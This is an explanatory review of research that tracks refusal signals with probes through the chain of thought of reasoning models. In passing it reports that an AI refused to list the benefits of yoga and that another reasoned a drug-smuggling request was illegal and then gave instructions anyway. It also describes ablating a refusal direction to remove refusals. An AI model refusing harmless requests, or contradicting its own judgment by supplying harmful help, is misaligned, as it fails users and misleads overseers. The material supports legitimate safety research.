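# How the refusal signal changes during a reasoning model's chain of thought

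## What the refusal signal is and how it is followed through a chain of thought

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as a request for a nerve gas recipe. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before the answer, and the chain written on one occasion is called a reasoning trace. The refusal signal is whatever lets an observer predict, at a given point in the trace, whether the answer will be a refusal. Researchers follow this signal through the trace to find out when the outcome is settled and whether the reasoning settles it.

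### Where the decision can fall

A chat model without reasoning begins its answer with its first tokens, such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can", so whatever determines whether it refuses has to happen by the time it picks the first one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) cites earlier work in which safety training mostly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens and had little effect on the rest.

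A reasoning model generates hundreds or thousands of tokens, called the trace, between the request and the answer. The decision to refuse or comply could come before the trace starts, during it, or at the step from the trace to the answer. "Decision" here means the point at which the computation has fixed the outcome, though this may happen in stages. For example, the probability of refusal might be 70% after the request, rise to 90% after the first sentence of the trace, and stay there for the rest of it.

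### Hidden states and the linear probe

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates a vector of numbers for that token, and the vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this vector typically has around four thousand entries. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of the fifth sentence of a chain of thought can contain information about the request and the previous four sentences.

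A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of those entries. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, write it as

$$\text{refusal score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a vector of weights of the same length, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that hidden states from refusals come out high and the others low.

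Suppose the hidden state had only three entries, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and training had produced $w = (0.8, 0.4, -1)$ and $b = -0.2$. The weighted sum is $1.6 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.7$. Adding $b$ gives 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the predicted chance of refusal is about 62%. Some sentences later the hidden state is $(0.5, -1, 1.5)$. The same arithmetic gives $\sigma(-1.7)$, a refusal score of about 0.15. Repeating this at every token gives a curve over the trace. Traces differ in length, so Yin and colleagues rescale position to run from 0 to 100 before averaging the curves.

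The token positions used to train a probe matter. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on 256 examples, using the last token of each sequence in the last layer, and then applied it to every token of the prompt and the trace, including mid-trace positions it was not trained on. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained theirs on the first token of the trace and tested it at that same position on held-out prompts. This is safer, but it measures the signal at only one position and can't show how it changes along the trace.

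The idea that refusal has a simple linear form comes from work on chat models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of hidden states. When they erased the component along that direction everywhere in the model, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the model refused harmless requests too. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

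### Three signals that can disagree

Besides the refusal score, researchers track the refusal rate after a prefix. They cut the trace at some sentence, restart the model from there many times, and take the share of restarts that end in a refusal. They also track the stance of the text, which is whether a sentence, as written, leans toward refusal, toward compliance or neither way. Ri and colleagues had three commercial language models label every sentence −1, 0 or +1 for stance and took the majority label.

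The term "refusal score" means different things in different papers. Arditi and colleagues define it as 1 if the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" and 0 otherwise. Ri and colleagues use it for the share of four classifiers that label the final answer a refusal. Only Yin and colleagues use it for a reading of hidden states.

The request in this example is "My neighbour is away and her cat is locked in. How do I open her front door without a key?" The request, the trace and all the numbers below are invented.

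| Sentence of the trace | Stance | Refusal score | Refusals in 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants to get into a home that belongs to someone else. | neutral | 0.58 | 31 |
| The cat may have no food, so I can explain how to slip the latch. | compliance | 0.66 | 4 |
| But this could be a burglar with a good story, and I shouldn't help a burglar. | refusal | 0.71 | 3 |
| The cat makes it plausible, so I'll describe the latch. | compliance | 0.22 | 0 |

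At the third sentence, the text leans toward refusal and the probe gives refusal a 71% chance, yet 97 of 100 restarts end with instructions for the latch. One sentence earlier, the text leans toward compliance while the probe still points to refusal. The three measurements can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure different things. Stance describes the wording of the text. The refusal score is high when a hidden state resembles those of refusals in the training set, and talk of burglars may be enough to produce that resemblance. The refusal rate is the share of restarts in which the model goes on to refuse. An outcome is conventionally called locked when at least 95% of restarts end the same way, and this one locks at the second sentence, before the worry about burglars appears.

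The refusal rate is the most direct of these measurements for finding when the outcome is settled, but it also takes the most compute. Restarting 100 times at each sentence of a 40-sentence trace takes 4,000 generations, whereas the probe needs one weighted sum per token. Researchers therefore use fewer restarts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used 10 per prefix. With 10 restarts, a true refusal rate of 20% still produces no refusals about one time in nine, which makes the outcome look settled when it isn't.

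There are also two ways to restart. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model write the rest of the trace and then the answer, which measures the answer the reasoning leads to. Ri and colleagues cut the trace and make the model answer at once, which measures what it would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. The two results could differ a good deal if the model reverses its decision late in the trace.

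### Recognising harm and being about to refuse

Here, a model recognises harm if its hidden states carry the information that the request is harmful, and it is about to refuse if they carry the information that a refusal is coming. The two are hard to separate because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that detects one can be mistaken for a probe that detects the other.

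Harmfulness and refusal can be told apart using prompts where the two don't match. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful prompts that three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had accepted, and harmless prompts that the same models had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states of accepted harmful prompts resembled those of other harmful prompts. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those of other accepted prompts. Refused harmless prompts resembled other harmless prompts at the first position and other refused prompts at the second. Removing the markers lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%, so a good part of the refusal in these models seems to form in the few tokens after the request ends.

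Zhao and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to an affirmative reply, while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". This is stronger evidence than the clusters because it shows that the two directions have different effects on the same prompt.

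A model can recognize that a prompt is harmful and still answer it. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 (explained below; 1 is perfect). Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still got a harmful answer although the model's hidden states already marked them as dangerous. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares refusal with broader moral judgment. In the chat model OLMo-3-7B, refusal depended on a narrow harm cue and hardly at all on the wider moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong. The causal test covers only that model. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, refusal also draws on harm, but the reasoning trace could lead the model either to refuse or to comply, so recognizing harm did not determine the outcome there either.

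Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on non-refusals from ordinary conversations. Because every refused prompt was harmful and every answered one was harmless, the probe could not learn to separate refusal from harmfulness. A high refusal score in the middle of a trace may then mean that a refusal is coming, or only that the model has recognized the harm. Yin and colleagues themselves take the long stretch of high scores as a sign of recognition. The interpretation of the refusal cliff, the sharp fall of the score at the last tokens of the reasoning, depends on which of the two the probe was tracking.

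### What counts as a refusal, and of what

Each of these studies needs a label for the final answer. The oldest method searches the answer for stock refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues used it but added a separate safety classifier, because phrase matching cannot detect whether the answer contains harmful content. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that is given the prompt and the final answer but not the trace, and scores from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly the answer complies. Ri and colleagues used four safety classifiers and counted an answer as a refusal if at least three voted that way, so a tie counted as compliance.

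The labelling rules differ most on answers that fall between refusal and compliance. Suppose the model tells the cat's rescuer to ring the landlord or a locksmith and says nothing about latches. A phrase search finds no apology and records compliance. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge model to count safe alternatives without the requested content as a refusal. The judge must count a warning followed by the requested content as compliance, and also partial help if it includes harmful details. Borderline requests tend to produce these in-between answers, so some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they label them.

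Each prompt has a label, which comes from the dataset and not from the model's answer. Harmful prompts range from blunt requests to disguised ones, and the choice between them greatly affects the results. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench and 91.2% of those in FORTRESS, a set of expert-written requests about national security and public safety. Benign prompts may be ordinary requests, or harmless questions that sound bad, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Borderline prompts lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Yamaguchi and colleagues included them because there is nothing to predict if a model always refuses or always complies. The labels are used to calculate two error rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless ones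 that it refuses.

### Reading the metrics

AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance, so it doesn't require a cutoff. If three refusals score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two compliances score 0.5 and 0.2, the refusal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

Balanced accuracy does need a threshold. It is the average of the share of refusals that the classifier flags and the share of compliances that it correctly leaves unflagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that were refusals) and recall (the share of refusals that were flagged).

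Plain accuracy can be misleading when the classes are unequal. In a sample of 1,000 answers with 100 refusals, a rule that always predicts compliance is right 90% of the time but never detects a refusal, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its F1 is 0. A probe that detects 80 of the refusals and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 compliances has a lower plain accuracy, 89%, but a balanced accuracy of 85% and an F1 of 0.59. With the same error rates on 500 refusals and 500 compliances, the probe's F1 rises to 0.84. F1 also depends on which outcome is the target. In the first sample, the probe's F1 would be 0.94 with compliance as the target. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the class proportions and the target match.

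AUROC can also mislead by making a probe that only recognizes harm appear to predict refusal. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 500 harmful prompts and 50 of 500 benign ones, and a probe detects harm perfectly but nothing else. The probe predicts refusal no better than chance within either group, yet its AUROC for refusal over all 1,000 prompts is 0.85. Ri and colleagues guard against this by reporting results for harmful and benign prompts separately as well as together, and the separate figures are the ones to look at.

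Ri and colleagues choose their cutoffs to maximise balanced accuracy on data kept separate from the test examples. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which tested probes for harmful requests, found that a cutoff chosen on one dataset does not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

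### Which models researchers have studied

Training a probe requires a model's hidden states, which outsiders can get only if the weights are public. This largely determines which models are studied. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two DeepSeek-R1 distillations of 7 and 8 billion parameters (small models trained to imitate the traces of a much larger one), Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and used Qwen3-32B to check the effect of size. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) followed a safety concept through the traces of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The refusal studies mostly use much smaller models than Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, which uses probes to predict the answers that GPT-OSS-120B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 will give to multiple-choice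 questions. Both Yamaguchi and colleagues and Ri and colleagues list the restriction to open models among their limitations.

No developer appears to have published a refusal curve over the reasoning of a closed model, though some have the tools to produce one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes linear probes that run at every token as the model writes and average over neighbouring tokens to avoid false alarms. These probes estimate whether the exchange is harmful, not whether the model will refuse. Google's probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also detect misuse. The closest work on refusal itself is in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where researchers traced the internal features behind the word "I" at the start of one refusal to explain how to make a bomb. The trace covers only that token, and the model did no reasoning before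 its answer.

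## What can be read before the model has written any reasoning

Whether a model will refuse must be partly predictable before the trace begins, because a model refuses some requests far more often than others. To measure how predictable it is, Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the trace, when the model has processed the whole request but has not yet reasoned about it.

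### The first-token probe

The harmful prompts were 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get around safety training, and the 500 requests in FORTRESS. Blunter sets such as AdvBench would have left few compliances to predict, because Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B comply with only about 4% of AdvBench. The 6,750 benign prompts came from five sets of harmless questions that tend to set off refusals. Ri and colleagues used a smaller pool of 2,885 benign prompts for most of their other experiments. They presumably enlarged it here because some models rarely refuse harmless questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused 6% of the smaller pool, or about 170 prompts.

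Each model answered each prompt once, and the four safety classifiers voted on each answer. The probe was trained to predict that vote from the last-layer hidden state at the first token. Ri and colleagues rescaled every entry of the hidden state to the same spread and kept the 100 principal components along which the hidden states vary most. They then fitted a logistic regression to these components, using the same weighted sum and sigmoid as before, with a penalty on large weights. Without these restrictions, the probe could fit chance patterns in the training data, because each hidden state has thousands of entries and there were sometimes only a few hundred refusals.

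The probe was tested by five-fold cross-validation. The examples were split into five parts, and a probe trained on four of them predicted the fifth. This was repeated for each part, so every example has a prediction from a probe that was not trained on it.

Across the four models, Ri and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.948 and a balanced accuracy of 0.763 to 0.878. (The abstract on the conference site has slightly higher figures, at least 0.85 and about 90%.) When they pooled harmful and benign prompts, the AUROC was higher still:

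| Model | AUROC from the hidden state | AUROC from the text of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The pooled figure for Qwen3-8B is above 0.948, so the range of 0.840 to 0.948 must describe each kind of prompt separately.

The last column is a control. Ri and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the text of the first token, without its hidden state, to check that the probe wasn't just relying on which word came first. The control's AUROC stayed near 0.5 in three models and reached 0.6 in GPT-OSS-20B. Olmo's value of exactly 0.500 would be expected if all its traces opened with the same token, since the classifier would then have no way to tell them apart.

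### What the scores can and cannot show

The pooled figures could in principle come from recognising harm alone, but on these prompts that would not get a probe very far, because the models make many mistakes on them. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 44.9% of the benign ones. If the second rate also holds in the larger benign pool, about 38% of its refusals and 15% of its compliances were on harmful prompts. A probe that detected harmful prompts perfectly and knew nothing else would have an AUROC of

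$$0.5 + \frac{0.38 - 0.15}{2} \approx 0.61$$

The same arithmetic gives 0.55 to 0.60 for the other three models. The probe scores far higher, at 0.90 to 0.97, so it must be using finer-grained information than whether a prompt is harmful or harmless.

What the probe detects could still be a property of the request. If a model nearly always refuses requests about explosives and nearly always answers requests about fraud, a probe that recognised only these two topics would accurately predict refusals among harmful requests without detecting any decision. The text control doesn't rule this out, because it covers the first word the model writes and not the user's request. A harder test would compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text of the request. If the classifier did as well, the hidden state would add little to what the prompt alone could predict.

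A probe can also have a high AUROC when many outcomes are still undecided. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the model always refuses 25, always answers 25, and refuses each of the other 50 with probability 0.5. A probe that recovered these odds exactly would give the three groups scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Its AUROC would be 0.875 and its balanced accuracy 0.75, although half of the outcomes were undecided when the trace began. The scores reported by Ri and colleagues are roughly this high or higher, so the probe alone cannot establish that the outcome is settled at the first token. The probe also cannot distinguish two traces of the same prompt that begin with the same word, because the hidden state at that point is the same in both.

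Balanced accuracy can also make the probe seem more useful than it would be in practice. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the 2,500 harmful prompts and refused about 330. A probe that classified 85% of each group correctly would flag about 280 refusals, but it would also flag about 325 compliances, so more than half of its refusal warnings would be false.

The early signal also depends on how a model was trained. Ri and colleagues repeated the probe on models with additional safety training. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which train the model on reasoning traces from elsewhere, lowered the first-token AUROC by 0.11 on average. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use traces the model wrote itself, left it about the same. Perhaps imitating someone else's traces weakens the link between the model's first reaction to a request and what it finally does. Ri and colleagues do not know at which stage of the original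 training the signal arises.

### The jump at the end of the prompt

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, in a stage called prefill. To find where in the prompt the signal arises, Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 equally spaced positions between the start of the user's request and the end of the input. They left out the fixed markers of the chat format, which are the same for every prompt.

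Besides AUROC and balanced accuracy, they measured how far apart refusals and compliances lie in the space of hidden states. Their measure is a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio,

$$J = \frac{\lVert \mu_R - \mu_C \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_W}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average hidden states of the two groups and $\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_W$ is the total variance within the groups. If the averages lie 2 units apart and the variance within the groups adds up to 16, $J$ is 4/16, or 0.25. If the averages move to 4 units apart while the spread stays the same, $J$ rises to 1.

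All three measures stayed weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, in all four models and for both harmful and benign prompts. AUROC and balanced accuracy rose slightly before that, and the jump was clearest in $J$. Ri and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model consolidates the outcome late in the prompt, so its visible reasoning starts from an existing result.

Part of the weakness earlier in the prompt is unavoidable, because a hidden state in the middle of a request has no information about the second half. A request to mix two chemicals may turn out to be about cleaning a drain or harming a neighbour. But if missing information were the whole explanation, the scores should rise steadily as more of the request comes in.

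The jump may also come from the choice of layer. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, which in the middle of a prompt is the user's next word. Information about refusal could therefore be present in the middle layers but hardly visible in the last one. At the end of the prompt, the model has to prepare its own first words, so information that affects them moves into the last layer. If this explanation is right, the jump marks where the signal becomes readable in the last layer, which may be later than where it forms.

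Zhao and colleagues likewise found the refusal signal of chat models just after the end of the request. The signal was therefore around the boundary between the user's text and the model's own in both studies, which covered models with and without written reasoning.

The separation at the first token also appears in models beyond the main four. Ri and colleagues computed $J$ for five more, including Qwen3-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it was high at the start of the trace in all of them. It falls later and rises again at the end.

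### An affirmative first word

The first word of the trace gives almost no hint of whether the model will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The vast majority began with an affirmative word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. In a chat model without reasoning, this opening would be a fairly good sign that the model was going to comply, but in these reasoning models it seems to be just part of the usual format.

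Yang and colleagues also looked at the hidden states, with a different measure from that of Ri and colleagues. For each reasoning model they took a chat model from the same family and located the attention components that matter for its refusals. From these components they derived one refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer $l$. The strength of refusal at token $t$ is then the average projection of the hidden states onto these vectors:

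$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. To check that vectors from a chat model mean anything in a reasoning model, they added them to the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter model, and its attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%. Subtracting them raised it to 75%.

While the models processed a harmful prompt, $S_t$ in the reasoning model partly tracked $S_t$ in the chat model. At the first generated token, $S_t$ stayed high in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model. Yang and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse".

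The average refusal signal can collapse at the same token where a probe can predict the outcome, and both apparently happen in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It is the 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues studied, and one of the five additional models in which Ri and colleagues found a high $J$ at the start of the trace. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured the average level of the signal over harmful prompts, whereas a probe depends on the differences between prompts. Suppose two requests that the model will refuse score 5 and 4 at the end of the prompt, and two that it will answer score 3 and 2. If all four scores fall by 4 at the next token, the average drops from 3.5 to −0.5, but the refused requests still score higher than the answered ones, so the AUROC is still 1.

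It is less clear whether the collapse causes the harmful answers. Yang and colleagues tested this by forcing the trace to start differently. Making it begin with the single token "Safety" cut the attack success rate on the StrongREJECT prompts from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Adding the refusal direction at the first token instead cut the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%. They also trained a single artificial token to go at the end of the prompt, which cut the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. A token trained in the same way for the beginning of the prompt did not help. The end-of-prompt token also raised the rate of wrong responses on XSTest, a test for over-refusal, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model.

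These experiments show that a very small change at the start of the trace can reverse many outcomes, so an outcome can be predictable at the first token without being fixed there. They don't show that the natural drop in $S_t$ makes the models comply. A trace that starts with "Safety" will probably go on to discuss safety, which could prevent a harmful answer whether or not $S_t$ had collapsed before. The comparison between the two models also counts against a simple causal link. Yang and colleagues measured the collapse as the growth of the gap between the chat model and the reasoning model, relative to the size of the projections. It was 189% in the 8-billion-parameter model and only 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but the 7-billion-parameter model complied with more of the harmful requests. Some of the drop may reflect the word "Okay". A hidden state about to produce an affirmative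 word could well project less onto a refusal direction taken from a model about to apologise, and Yang and colleagues link the drop to the habit of opening with such a word.

### Concern without refusal in medical requests

Harm may be readable well before the end of the prompt, even if refusal isn't. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tracked both while Gemma-3-27B read clinical requests. Gemma-3-27B is a general chat model that takes text and images and writes no chain of thought before its answer. The paper uses "thoughts" to mean the model's hidden states after a second model has put them into words.

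That second model, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state and writes a short description of it. It is trained with a third model that has to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone, and it is rewarded only if the description preserves enough information to do this. Hauke and colleagues applied a published verbalizer to layer 41 of 62, at every token of the request and the answer. A language model without access to the request then labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

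The experiment used 20 unsafe requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. A safety concern appeared in the descriptions of the request for 11 of the 14 it refused, all 6 it complied with, and none of the ordinary questions. At this stage, the concern distinguished unsafe requests from ordinary ones but did not predict whether the model would refuse.

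Explicit refusal showed up later. It appeared in 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading the request. Once the model was writing, explicit refusal appeared in all 14 and in none of the six cases that the model answered. Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form only when the model starts generating.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion firmly. The difference in refusal language during the request was not significant ($p = 0.26$), but only six requests were answered. Even if none of those six had shown any refusal language, at least 8 of the 14 refused requests would have had to show it for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would have missed an early refusal signal of moderate strength. The benign questions were also easy to tell apart from the unsafe ones, and Hauke and colleagues expect the concern signal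 to give false alarms on harmless but sensitive medical material. The verbalizer adds further uncertainty, since its descriptions may include information that comes from the verbalizer itself rather than from the hidden state.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found the same order with a different method, with recognition of harm first and refusal afterwards. This order also fits the weak readings that Ri and colleagues got in the body of the prompt, because their probes had to predict the outcome and recognising harm was not enough for that. In Gemma, however, the refusal comes at the start of the answer, so the study does not show what happens when several hundred tokens of reasoning lie between the request and the answer.

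### Comparison with mathematics

Answers to reasoning problems can sometimes be read early too. Ri and colleagues compare their refusal result with two studies of such problems, Goodfire's *reasoning theater* and *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026). In both, the final answer to an easy question could often be decoded from the hidden states of the first tokens, which suggests that some of the later reasoning only justified an answer the model already had. The effect was much weaker on harder questions.

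The difference between easy and hard makes sense in mathematics. A model may have the product of 6 and 7 available as soon as it has read the question. The product of two five-digit numbers depends on intermediate results, and a model that cannot hold them all in one pass through its layers has to write them down. Until then, its hidden states may not contain an answer for a probe to find.

Deciding whether to refuse usually takes less work than solving a hard mathematics problem. There are only two outcomes, and the model chooses between them mostly by sorting the request into a familiar kind, which a network can do in a single pass. Ri and colleagues accept that an early readout is not in itself a failure, since the right decision is obvious for some prompts. Their prompts were hard in the sense that the models often got them wrong. But a disguised request can mislead a model at first reading,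 and that kind of error doesn't mean the model needed more steps. A request whose harm emerges only after several inferences, such as a list of ordinary purchases that together make a weapon, would be more like a hard mathematics problem. The first-token probe might do much worse on such requests.

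## How predictability changes while the model reasons

A probe can tell two attempts at the same request apart only once their texts differ. An ideal predictor with access to everything written so far could use these differences, and on average its predictions would never get worse as the trace grew. A probe uses only a single hidden state, which may not contain everything relevant from the earlier text, so its accuracy can rise, level off or fall during the reasoning.

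### Cutting the trace after every sentence

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tracked the signal in five open reasoning models. Three are s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their developers fine-tuned existing chat models on 1,000 science and mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. The other two are DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 800,000 samples. None of the five had further safety training after learning to reason, and most of their answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

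Chan and colleagues had the model reason about each request up to a fixed budget of 500 to 4,000 tokens, then cut the trace after every sentence and made the model answer from there. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe if it was a refusal or contained no harmful help, and unsafe otherwise. In s1.1-7B, a 500-token trace had about 33 sentences and a 4,000-token trace about 239. At the largest budget, the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT gave almost 75,000 pairs of partial trace and answer.

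The probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the final token of each sentence. Like Ri and colleagues, Chan and colleagues reduced it to its main components (here 50) and fitted a logistic regression. For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, with 500-token traces, the probe predicted whether the answer immediately after the cut would be safe, with an F1 of 0.69 for the safe class.

Chan and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which has an F1 of 0.27. Their guesser predicts "safe" as often as safe answers occur, so its precision and recall both equal the share of safe answers, and so does its F1. This means that about 27% of the answers were safe. But a rule that calls every answer safe does better than the guesser. Its recall is 1 and its precision 0.27, which gives

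$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.27 \times 1}{0.27 + 1} \approx 0.43$$

A probe with an F1 of 0.43 or less on these data may therefore have learned nothing useful.

### The probe against readers of the text

Predictions from the text of the trace were worse. On the same data, the language model GPT-4.1-nano and a classifier that looked for harmful content in the trace both reached an F1 of 0.52. ModernBERT, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.44. The probe also scored higher on two other sets of harmful requests, with 0.71 against 0.52 on SORRY-Bench and 0.74 against 0.65 on HarmBench.

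Seven graduate students in computer science tried the task on 60 traces. Those who first saw 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.52, and the others averaged 0.57. With so few students, the difference means little. A probe trained on the same 100 examples beat both groups and GPT-4.1, which had the examples in its prompt. Some students relied on trace length or on words such as "illegal", but found that neither reliably matched the outcome. In one case, s1.1 reasoned that smuggling drugs across a border is illegal and that it should not answer, but then gave instructions.

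The probe's lead is less clear for the two DeepSeek-R1 distillations. It had the best F1 score on both, at 0.56 and 0.58. But Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. By that measure, the best text classifier beat the probe on the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.61 to 0.54, and the two were about level on the 7-billion-parameter model.

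### Predicting several sentences ahead

So far the probe only had to predict the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning immediately. To test how well it predicts further ahead, Chan and colleagues define two quantities. The *prior* is the number of sentences the model has already written when the probe makes its prediction, and the *foresight* is the number still to come before the answer. A probe that reads a 60-sentence trace after sentence 10 has a prior of 10 and a foresight of 50.

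They first trained a separate probe for each combination of prior and foresight, using s1.1-7B with a budget of 4,000 tokens. With a prior of 30 to 40 sentences, F1 was about 0.50 to 0.60 when the answer lay 50 sentences ahead. With a prior of 0 to 5 sentences, F1 for distant answers was 0.35 to 0.40, which is no better than calling every answer safe if the share of safe answers was also about 27% here.

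The second method used a probe trained to predict the immediate answer to predict later ones too, without retraining. It did better than the probes trained for each distance. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome is largely determined early, with later sentences mostly elaborating on it. The amount of training data could also explain the result. For one combination of prior and foresight, each request provides a single example, so a specialised probe had at most 313 examples, while a probe trained on the immediate answers at every cut would have had many thousands.

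Chan and colleagues then plotted the accuracy of the second method against the share of the trace already written. F1 rose in a nearly straight line from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end. The line was the same for budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens, although the halfway point comes after about 16 sentences with the smaller budget and 120 with the larger. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on the share of the reasoning completed, and hardly at all on the number of sentences written. This fits poorly with another of their conclusions, that much of the predictive power emerges after 20 to 30 sentences, because 25 sentences are three quarters of the short trace but only a tenth of the long one.

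The two larger s1.1 models showed the same steady rise, but the curve levelled off in the DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Chan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data used to teach the models to reason.

### The dip in the middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues found a different pattern when they computed the Fisher ratio $J$ (the squared distance between the group averages divided by the variance within the groups) at 100 evenly spaced positions in each trace. $J$ was high at the first token, dropped through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. They call this pattern the "refusal valley" and found it in all four of their main models and all five additional ones.

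One of the additional models, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, is Phi-4-Reasoning after further reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Its dip was about as sharp as the original's. Ri and colleagues suggest that the extra training may not have moved the safety decision into the written reasoning. This interpretation assumes that a low $J$ means little information about the outcome is present at that point, but $J$ can fall without any loss of information.

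Suppose the hidden state has just two entries. At the first token, refusals average $(1, -1)$ and compliances $(-1, 1)$, so the squared distance between the averages is 8. Each entry has a variance of 1 within each group, which adds up to 4 over two entries and two groups. $J$ is then $8/4 = 2$. Halfway through the trace the averages are the same, but the topic of the current sentence now moves both entries up or down together. If this raises the variance of each entry to 3, the total within the groups triples to 12 and

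$$J = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67$$

The topic doesn't affect a probe that subtracts the second entry from the first. If the topic adds 2 to both entries, a refusal at $(1, -1)$ moves to $(3, 1)$ and a compliance at $(-1, 1)$ moves to $(1, 3)$, but the differences are still 2 and −2. If the entries are normally distributed and vary independently at the first token, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.98 at both points, although $J$ has fallen by two thirds. $J$ counts variance in every direction, whereas a trained probe can ignore directions unrelated to refusal.

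Hidden states probably vary more in the middle of real traces. Most traces of a given model begin with the same word, so their hidden states are similar at the first token. Halfway through, one trace may be in the middle of a chemical name while another is restating the request, so their last-layer hidden states will differ. The traces become more alike again near the end, as the model finishes its reasoning. This variation would produce such a valley even if the information about refusal stayed constant. The averages of the two groups may also move closer together in the middle, and $J$ alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

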